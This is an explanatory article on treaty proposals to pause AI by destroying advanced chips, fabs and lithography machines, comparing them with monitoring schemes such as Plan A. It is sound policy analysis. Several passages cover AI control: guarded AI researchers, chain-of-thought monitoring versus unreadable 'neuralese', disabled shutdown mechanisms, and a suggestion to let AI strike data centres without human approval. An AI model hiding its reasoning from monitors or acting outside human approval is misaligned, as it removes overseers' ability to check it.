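# Dismantling the Compute Supply Chain to Pause AI: Destroying AI Chips, Fabs and Lithography Machines by Treaty

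## What the proposal would destroy, and how AI chips are made

Dismantling the compute supply chain is a proposed way to pause AI development by destroying the hardware it depends on. Under an international treaty, governments would openly destroy much of the world's stock of advanced AI chips, along with some or all of the factories and machines that produce them. Inspectors would then watch for attempts to rebuild. Advocates want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They prefer destroying the hardware to monitoring it mainly because a treaty may collapse, and a collapse would matter less if the hardware were gone. The proposal has several versions, most only a few paragraphs long, which differ considerably on how much of the industry to destroy.

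"Compute" means both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. AI companies use it for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which people use the finished model. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 of these per second at the number precision developers commonly use for training. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

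*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" only for high-end data-centre processors aimed at AI work, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs, which excludes laptop processors. Price is a rough guide to whether a device contains such a chip. An H100 costs about $40,000 (Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*), so a cheaper device almost certainly does not contain one. Wiring hundreds of small chips together is a poor substitute, because communication delays and memory limits waste most of their nominal speed.

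### Versions of the proposal

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the non-profit Evitable, gave the proposal its name. In April 2026 he called for removing advanced chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and would buy back stray chips from anyone who handed them over, perhaps at well above the market price. Krueger thought that an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to persuade other countries to join. In an August interview for Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), he repeated his demand to stop building the chips, take some of the existing ones offline, and get rid of the factories and technology behind them.

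The proposal is less clear about where the removal would stop. Krueger treats the most advanced fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, as the minimum. He then traces the supply chain back through the lithography machines to the mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, an important source of the very pure quartz needed to produce wafers. He concedes that governments might have to remove more, but expects consumers to lose little apart from AI. But advanced phone processors are made in the same fabs as AI chips, so any such plan has to specify which production lines would survive, and the April version did not.

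The discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A* produced a longer list of things to destroy. *Plan A* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project also sketched alternatives, including a full shutdown called Plan S. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of the scenario and its critics, the project doesn't recommend Plan S because such an agreement would be unstable over time and its breakdown could be very bad.

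In July 2026 a commenter on the project's announcement proposed a fix. As part of the deal, China and US allies would destroy a large share of existing GPUs, the fabs, the cutting-edge lithography machines that print with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the equipment needed to build those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that the companies lost their collective knowledge. The commenter estimated that if the treaty then failed, the parties would need 10 to 20 years to get back to cutting-edge AI. Someone evidently on the project replied that the idea was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but doubted that it would cope with secret programmes.

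The proposal would disperse people as well as destroy machines, because knowledge at the leading firms is spread across many employees. No single employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, knows how to produce one. Krueger credits this with protecting the company against industrial espionage. If a treaty scrapped the equipment but left the teams together, much of the capability would remain.

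The commenter would carry out the destruction on the first day, whereas Plan A uses it as a threat to keep both countries in the agreement. Under Plan A, both countries keep their chips and add many more, but each can destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks. The scenario calls this arrangement "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

A second commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed ending production of both EUV machines and the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones, then shutting down the machines already in use. The existing stock of GPUs would shrink as chips wore out, and governments could speed this up by buying chips and either destroying them or using them for work such as scientific simulation. The commenter expected technology to fall back to about its 2005 level, though the exact level could be chosen. That date looks too recent for a complete ban, since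 chipmakers already depended on DUV in 2005. Shutting down every DUV machine would push chip production back to the technology of the 1990s and affect nearly all modern electronics.

Krueger's newest version, in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), moves in the opposite direction. It presents a "hardwired" pause, which he and a team of 26 researchers worked out in a paper. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and replace the existing stock with "inference-only" chips, which can run only approved models. A thief or smuggler who obtained one could not use it to develop a stronger model. The plan still removes today's AI chips, but it needs working fabs to build the replacements, so it gives up the long rebuild time that the July commenter wanted. It also depends on the new chips resisting modification by a state with good engineers, which is not a concern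 with shredded chips.

### An older argument about chip factories

The idea that a state could slow progress in computing by restricting chip fabs is older than the current AI industry. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed it in *Slowing Moore's Law*, which uses data mostly from around 2012. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern argued that regulating fabs globally could delay brain emulation, the running of a copied human brain as software, because it would take enormous computing power.

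Gwern compares the semiconductor industry to a bow tie, because many skills, materials and tools flow into a handful of factories, and chips for all kinds of uses flow out. A government looking for leverage should therefore focus on the factories. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and fewer could make each new generation of chips. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nm, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm. Rising costs drove the others out. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was preparing one at more than $26 billion, comparable to the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars.

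Gwern argues that economies of scale are too strong for regulation to scatter the chip industry into small workshops beyond any government's reach. Even if it did scatter, small fabs would make more expensive chips and improve them more slowly, so a regulator who wanted delay would still get it. If the fabs were destroyed while research continued, the knowledge would be "sterile", because engineers could make each new chip only by hand and in small quantities.

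This is close to the present proposal, and the most advanced production is now more concentrated than the essay's figures show, which strengthens its argument. But Gwern did not recommend the policy, writing that it would need a very solid case, which Gwern could not supply. More expensive processors would most affect cheap embedded devices and poor countries, and slower growth leads to deaths.

### From design to data centre

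An AI chip starts as a design, usually drawn up by a company that owns no factory. Nvidia is the leading designer, AMD competes with it, and Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, also lists Intel and newer firms such as Cerebras and Groq. Designs are a poor first target for destruction because they are files, which people can copy, and they are useless without a factory that can make the chips.

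The physical supply chain begins with wafers. Manufacturers grow a single crystal from very pure molten silicon and slice it into thin discs, which are 300 mm across for advanced chips. PauseAI names Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and Siltronic of Germany as the main suppliers. A fab then coats each wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically under light. Most photoresist comes from the Japanese companies JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, and DuPont is an American source. Ordinary chips need both materials as well, so cutting off the supply would stop their production along with that of AI chips.

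Most of the proposals concentrate on lithography, the step in which a machine projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto the coated wafer. Chemicals then wash away part of the photoresist, and other tools etch the exposed areas, add new material or alter the silicon's electrical properties. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, in a sequence of a thousand steps or more, and an error in any of them can ruin the chip. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit in a given area. The industry labels each generation by its process node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips, although the label no longer matches any particular measurement on the chip.

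The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The most capable DUV machines use light of 193 nm. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm, which air and glass both absorb, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. A fab without EUV can still print fine features by splitting one layer across several DUV exposures, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made 7 nm chips this way, and PauseAI cites a 2024 report that it could reach 5 nm, with low yields. DUV machines are therefore part of the AI supply chain, even though the best chips are no longer made with them alone.

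ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and it relies on the German firm Zeiss for the optics. PauseAI doubts that anyone else could make them. According to PauseAI, ASML's Chinese rival SMEE was still at 28 nm with DUV. Press reports quoted in the AI 2040 discussion describe a prototype EUV machine in China, but it had not produced working chips when they were published.

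PauseAI prices a lithography machine at $200 million, while *AI breakout time*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives $400 million for an EUV machine. The gap roughly matches the price difference between ASML's standard EUV models and its newest ones. Either figure supports the post's argument that halting production at one company could lock down the whole chain, and that inspectors can trace a $400 million sale much more easily than a $40,000 one. Anyone trying to bypass ASML would first have to develop cutting-edge lasers and optics, and a treaty body could watch the suppliers and specialists in each field.

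Fabrication is almost as concentrated. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Samsung and Intel trail it by perhaps a few years, and SMIC by more. TSMC's 3 nm lines produce the leading AI chips of 2026, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU. These lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, and TSMC has postponed maintenance to keep them going. Customers have already booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. TSMC's first Arizona fab now makes 4 nm chips, and the company plans five more fabs there as part of a $165 billion investment, so a growing share of the fabs that a treaty would have to close are in the United States.

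The CNAS figures also show how much of these fabs' output is not for AI. The same kind of wafer is used to make smartphone processors, computer CPUs and networking chips. Phones and other products have historically taken much more of the advanced capacity than AI has. AI companies expanded by outbidding the makers of those products for production slots, and only recently began to run into the total capacity of some lines. A treaty that demolished the 3 nm lines would also stop production of the Apple processors made on them.

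An AI processor needs memory beside it that can deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Manufacturers build this high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, by stacking several chips of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated booms and busts have left three dominant ones, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and AI now makes up most of the demand for DRAM, according to CNAS. PauseAI says the three companies also use ASML's EUV machines to make HBM. The dismantling proposals focus less on memory fabs than on TSMC, but the handful of firms that run these fabs, which are mostly outside Taiwan, could also halt the supply of current AI chips.

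Packaging joins the processor dies to stacks of HBM. TSMC's method, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), mounts them side by side on a common base with very dense wiring between them. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS. ASE, also Taiwanese, is a large independent packaging firm. Packaging capacity can limit output even when wafers are available. For example, analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of a CoWoS shortage.

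The chips then go into servers, and the servers into data centres, where thousands of chips can share cooling, electricity and fast connections. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. CNAS estimates that production of AI compute is growing more than threefold a year. If output had tripled every year for several years and no chips had been retired, about two-thirds of all AI compute would be less than a year old. Halting production would therefore matter a great deal even before anyone destroyed a chip. At that rate, each year of delay would roughly triple the amount of compute to be removed under a treaty.

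### Why compute is thought governable

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the input governments can most readily control, for four reasons. It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can withhold a physical object much more easily than a method that anyone can copy. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and work out what they can do. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, as the preceding steps show.

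All four properties would help a treaty body that wanted to destroy hardware, but Sastry and colleagues had milder measures in mind. Their examples include a registry of chips, mandatory reports of large training runs and limits on how many chips an operator can network together. They do discuss changing the overall pace of AI progress, but they recommend leaving small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute alone. The proposal to shut down DUV production would go against that advice. They also list weaknesses in any compute-based policy. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with fewer chips, some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, and controls give people a reason to evade them.

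Small enough groups of chips are hard to detect. *Is a pause enforceable?*, the authors' summary of a July 2026 paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run requires more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that active concealment could raise this threshold. At $40,000 apiece, 10,000 H100s cost $400 million, the same price the LessWrong post gives for one EUV machine. A buyer can split the chip order among many sellers and sites, while an EUV machine is a single very large object with only one possible supplier. Krueger is more confident about the chips as well, and says that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of those in existence. That figure comes from his own team's analysis, and the remaining fraction still matters if it ends up in one place.

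*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, similarly concludes that tracking new chip production looks considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and distributed. This advantage depends on production staying concentrated at a small number of sites, which makes both inspection and dismantling feasible. A manufacturing method that needs no massive fabs, a possibility the study raises but calls speculative, would end that concentration.

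## Why destroy the hardware instead of monitoring it

Inspecting the chip industry would cost much less than dismantling it, so most proposed pause treaties would leave the chips and fabs in place and rely on inspections. The case for destroying the hardware depends on what happens after such a treaty fails.

### The treaty-breakdown argument

Arms-control agreements between rivals often end while the danger they address remains. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to Plan A, gives two examples in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, held for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis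 and colleagues, 2025) adds the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had no end date but which the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations.

The AI Futures Project expects its own treaty to be fragile. It puts the chance that the agreement in Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent, according to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and a 25-year pause would have only about a one in five chance of surviving intact. (Individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening at all.)

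If a country leaves the treaty after a ten-year pause and its chips are still in their racks, its government can send the inspectors home and soon begin a large training run. Its rivals have the same option, so each has a reason to start before the others do. If the chips and fabs have been destroyed, a country that leaves has to rebuild them first. The July commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that governments could use the 10 to 20 years of rebuilding to revive the treaty. Scher and colleagues do not favour dismantling, but they also think a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give others much more time to intervene.

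The argument for destroying hardware works only if rebuilding takes longer than repairing the diplomatic damage. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for cutting arsenals below their existing level. The signatories scrapped dozens of capital ships but kept their shipyards. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and by the end of 1941 several navies had new battleships in service. Destroying AI chips but keeping the fabs would likewise leave countries able to rebuild. It would cause some delay, but much less than destroying both.

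Destroying the hardware could also change the odds that a treaty collapses, though it is hard to say in which direction. A government gains less by leaving if it must then wait years for its first chips. But a small stock of chips is worth more when hardly any others exist, as the AI Futures Project said of covert projects in a reply. The first country to rebuild might therefore expect a large advantage. The 48 percent estimate is for Plan A's agreement, and there is no good reason to assume that it also applies to a dismantling treaty.

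### Designs that keep the hardware

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence, but it would preserve AI chips so that people could still use existing models. Each country would gather all but its smallest clusters into declared sites, where inspectors would check what the chips were being used for. Fabs would continue to make AI chips, and inspectors would track each new one to a declared site.

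According to the notes to Article V, the chips have to be gathered because the security features in current chips are too weak for anyone to trust a remote check on how their owner uses them. That leaves stationing inspectors beside the chips or destroying all existing stockpiles. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, so gathering might be temporary. An online version of the draft, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that chips at central sites would also be easier to destroy if a country kept violating the treaty.

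Scher and colleagues considered destroying the hardware at the outset. They concede that existing chips shorten the "breakout time", the time between a country deciding to build superintelligence and succeeding. But they doubt that a longer breakout time clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips, because they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty to be enough. Keeping the chips preserves the benefits of present-day AI. It also gives countries a reason to join, since only members could own large numbers of chips without provoking a response from the others.

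The draft does share some of the reasoning behind dismantling. Its governing council could cap the yearly output of AI chips so that no country could build up spare capacity for a breakout. The rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can supply new ones for many. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then leaves. If production couldn't be monitored, they would ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to confirm that they were making only other kinds of chip.

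Under the draft's withdrawal article, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The draft therefore requires dismantling only when a country leaves. This timing is its main weakness, because a government would have to surrender its most valuable equipment just after deciding that its supreme interests required it to quit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept working on weapons despite sanctions. They list stronger safeguards that could be added, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A dismantling treaty would instead require countries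 to give up the equipment on joining, when they are presumably most willing to cooperate.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would move their chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect, and both would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. Most of the progress would come from more chips, which the AI Futures Project prefers to progress through better algorithms as long as the threat of mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is credible. To make the threat credible, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If either side detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

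The project treats its shutdown option, Plan S, as a serious rival to Plan A. In the discussion of the scenario, one of the project's members wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Someone who had worked on the scenario preferred a version that aimed to buy more than 25 years. The project's case against Plan S, as hardlyworking1 summarizes it in *Executive summary*, is that it is better for superintelligence to arrive sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic race. But this assumes that the means of racing still exist when the treaty ends. Dismantling, which the project described as a variant of Plan S, would remove them.

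The same contributor described a compromise called Plan A*. Governments would let algorithmic progress continue but slow it substantially by restricting the supply of compute, instead of building many new data centres. The contributor thought that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. In a reply, the project counted it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. As described, Plan A* limits new supply without requiring anyone to scrap existing hardware. If the agreement failed, the parties could still race, but with far fewer chips than they would have had under Plan A.

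### How more compute could speed up a later race

A late breakdown of Plan A would be more dangerous than an early one, because the stock of compute keeps growing under the plan. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique from the research group Forethought, compares this growth to building large wooden structures in a city while a fire burns outside the gates. The fire stands for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next without waiting for new chips.

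Forethought takes its inputs from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows roughly fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies it by a little over 100. It grows roughly fivefold again the next year and then by about 60% a year for six years, which multiplies it by nearly 100 again by 2040. The project also estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

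A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion that began in 2033 would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one that began in 2030. By 2040 there would have been four steps, making an explosion 5^4 = 625 times faster, which Forethought gives as about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These figures depend heavily on the factor of five, which is a forecast about something that has never happened. With a factor of three, the explosion would be only 9 times faster in 2033 and 81 times faster in 2040. Even at 9 times faster, what would have taken a year would take about six weeks, which leaves a government little time to notice, decide and act.

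Applying the same rule in reverse gives a rough estimate of what destruction might achieve. If governments destroyed 99 percent of the 2030 chip stock, an explosion that would have taken one year would take 25 years. Forethought does not make this extrapolation, and the rule may not hold for such a small stock. With so few chips, an explosion might not start at all.

Algorithms are also part of the problem. Plan A requires companies to publish their new algorithms, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. Over time, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and knowledge to start a fast intelligence explosion, and any one of them could end the pause. A government that expected a rival to start one would be tempted to do so first.

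How much this should count against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Forethought gives two extreme cases. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent. People who are very pessimistic about AI therefore have less reason to worry about the extra compute, although they are also the most likely to favour a shutdown.

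Forethought suggests banning the construction of new compute and fabs and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. It leans towards this approach, without being sure that it is safer, because governments could reverse the ban and build more compute if they later found that they needed it. Governments that built the compute first and then found that they could not control it would have to destroy extremely valuable property, which they would be reluctant to do. This is a good argument for stopping construction early, but it also counts against demolition, because a government that had scrapped its fabs would need years to change course.

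### Would governments carry out the threat?

Plan A depends on MACD to make the extra compute safe, but Forethought doubts that anyone could act quickly enough. If inspectors took several days to detect a violation, the explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied its models and methods to another location and could then rebuild with a decisive lead. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms in its chips, or have troops ready to defend its data centres.

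But Forethought is most concerned that the other side would choose not to strike. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. If the same logic applied to data centres, neither country would destroy the other's, so violations would go unpunished, and Plan A needs them to be punished.

If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its data centres and join the race. Striking would do certain and immediate economic damage and weaken China's position. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Countries also hold some chips in "cold storage", outside the reach of MACD, divided according to their shares before the deal, 80 percent American and 8 percent Chinese. An exchange would leave the two countries with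 only these reserves, so China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. It would have good reason to strike only if its leaders were still convinced that a fast explosion threatened everyone, including themselves.

Destroying the data centres alone would not be enough, because a violator that still had its fabs could soon replace them, and one with billions of robots could soon replace the fabs. Plan A therefore confines fabs and robots to zones that the rival can easily destroy. By then they would make up most of the physical economy, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the economy too. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against MACD to be orders of magnitude greater. As one fix, it suggests letting highly reliable AI systems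 bomb the data centres without human approval. That would solve the problem of humans hesitating, but it would give AI a kind of decision that many supporters of a pause want humans to make.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether governments would recognise a violation. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it too. The sign of a dangerous AI project would be more like a consensus among experts who notoriously disagree. A government might also use MACD for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, if China came to depend less on GPUs than the United States did, it could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' compute. Plan A's only procedure for settling disputes before that point is bargaining and threats between national leaders. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would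 improve on the status quo, and welcomed better proposals.

Dismantling at the start removes the need for this kind of retaliation, since no large stock of compute is left to hold hostage. Governments that would refuse to destroy their data centres in a crisis may also refuse in peacetime, but the conditions would be more favourable. Both countries would give up their hardware together, while they were alarmed enough about AI to agree to a treaty and before AI and robots had grown into most of the economy. They would still have to be willing to stop anyone who tried to rebuild, but a new fab takes years to construct, so they would have more time to hesitate than they would in an intelligence explosion.

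### What a long pause is for

The best reason to keep the hardware is that AI itself might help make superintelligence safe, and plentiful compute could make that AI easier to check. Many current models work through a problem in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of deception. Developers might get more from the same number of chips with "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people cannot read. With plenty of compute, they can use large, legible models instead. Forethought considers this a major advantage of Plan A, though it leans against the plan overall. It adds that researchers will eventually have to learn how to make neuralese systems safe, unless governments intend to ban them forever.

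The other part is who does the research. As Alexander describes Plan A, the two countries would pause in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres, have other AIs and people watch them, and set them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years of effort. If the hardware were destroyed, the work would fall to human researchers with whatever small amount of compute the treaty allowed. For this reason, one person replying to the July commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a pause brings much less benefit if nobody advances AI or uses it heavily for useful work in the meantime, though they accepted that dismantling would do more good than harm.

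Scher and colleagues would not take that gamble, because early AIs with human-level abilities may be unable to solve the alignment problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires AIs that either share our goals already or do honest work under guard if they don't, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely on their face. Another commenter on the announcement argued that some of the most promising safety research, such as MIRI's, is theoretical and will need almost no large-scale compute for decades. On that view, dismantling the hardware would stop dangerous work with little effect on useful research. This argument will not convince anyone who expects alignment to come mainly from experiments on capable models.

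The July commenter wanted a long pause for a different reason, which was that the world might improve. The commenter suggested that in the next hundred years it could make as much progress towards democracy, stability and peace as Europe has since 1926. If the great powers of 2126 were as friendly as France and Germany are now, they could restart AI development slowly and with less fear of one another. The commenter admitted that the argument is weaker for anyone who expects the treaty to fail early or doubts that the long-term trend is good.

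The European example supports both sides. France and Germany did become friends, but a treaty signed in 1926 would first have had to survive the Second World War. A monitored pause would probably not have survived it, while dismantling the industry might have delayed the race until after the war if the fighting countries had not made rebuilding a priority. Wartime governments have built new industries very quickly when they thought victory depended on them, so peacetime estimates of the rebuild time could be too long.

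Some participants in the discussion hoped the time would allow genetic engineering to produce people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem, or wise enough to put off superintelligence for longer. A member of the AI Futures Project doubted that the whole population could gain much from this within 30 years, or probably even 60. The member also questioned whether more intelligent people would be more cautious, given how many very intelligent people already work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

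Alexander worries that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay would become more likely the longer a pause lasted, while further delay would do less and less to reduce the danger from AI. He thinks a pause would start to do more harm than good after decades, not centuries. By that standard, the July commenter's hundred years would be too long, but the 10 to 20 years that dismantling might add after a treaty failed would not necessarily be.

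## Finding and destroying the existing AI chips

Most of the world's AI compute is in very large data centres owned by a few American companies, and governments could find and empty those quickly. The rest is spread over many smaller owners, and smugglers have already moved some of it across borders. The effect of a dismantling treaty depends largely on how much of the rest inspectors can find.

### The size and location of the stock

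Chip companies rarely publish exact sales figures, so every world total is an estimate. The most detailed come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Its newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were probably running, assuming a chip takes three months to get from the seller into service.

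World capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026). If that pace holds, the total will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 higher, at roughly sixfold.

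Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 percent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, most of them its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The other owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own hardware, and national laboratories.

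The best-known AI developers own few of the existing AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which adverts and posts people see, and cloud companies rent out many more to other customers. Destroying the whole stock would therefore disrupt many services besides chatbots.

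About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips, but many are slower models. Epoch AI works out these shares mainly from customs records, which is possible because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the compute through legal purchases. Smuggled chips add about 3 percent, which explains most of the gap between that 5 percent and the 10 percent located in China.

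Single sites can hold a large part of a country's compute. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed a data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

### Which chips the treaty would cover

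Owners can't declare their chips until negotiators have agreed on which ones count. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The case for such a low limit rests on how long so few chips would need for a large training run:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Speed is in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the fraction of the nominal speed that the chips reach in practice. The training run for xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest run of known size in July 2026. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some undisclosed runs are probably larger by now.

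Sixteen H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by this number gives 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years. The same calculation for larger clusters gives much shorter times:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,980 years |
| 1,000 | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years |
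| 100,000 | 116 days |

An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which major AI companies now widely use for training, so a skilled developer could halve these times. A run ten times larger would take ten times as long. In practice, 16 chips could not train a frontier model because they don't have enough memory.

Alongside the chip limit, Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Using 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could run a medium-sized project without permission long before they could break the ban. The ban is strict by current standards. It would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24, though neither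 was the most advanced model of its time.

A dismantling treaty could use the same 16-chip threshold, but it would also need to limit the total number of chips kept. If 100,000 laboratories and companies each kept 16 H100s, they would have 1.6 million between them, almost as much compute as China had at the end of 2025. A government could collect these chips quickly if it decided to leave the treaty. One remedy is to license each small cluster and cap the number of licences per country.

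Phones and laptops fall far below any sensible threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. A government might barely manage to enlist that many, but not in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer devices.

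Gaming graphics cards are harder to classify. The fastest cost a few thousand dollars and do arithmetic at a sizeable fraction of an H100's speed, but they lack the fast connections that let thousands of data-centre chips work together. If the treaty counted them by their combined speed, a warehouse full of gaming cards would exceed the limit, but a card in a home computer would not.

Consumer hardware also improves. If its output were on course to reach about twice the present level, governments under Plan A would consider limiting production or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, output would reach that level in the mid-2030s. The problem would be smaller under a treaty that closed the most advanced fabs, because those fabs also make the fastest consumer chips.

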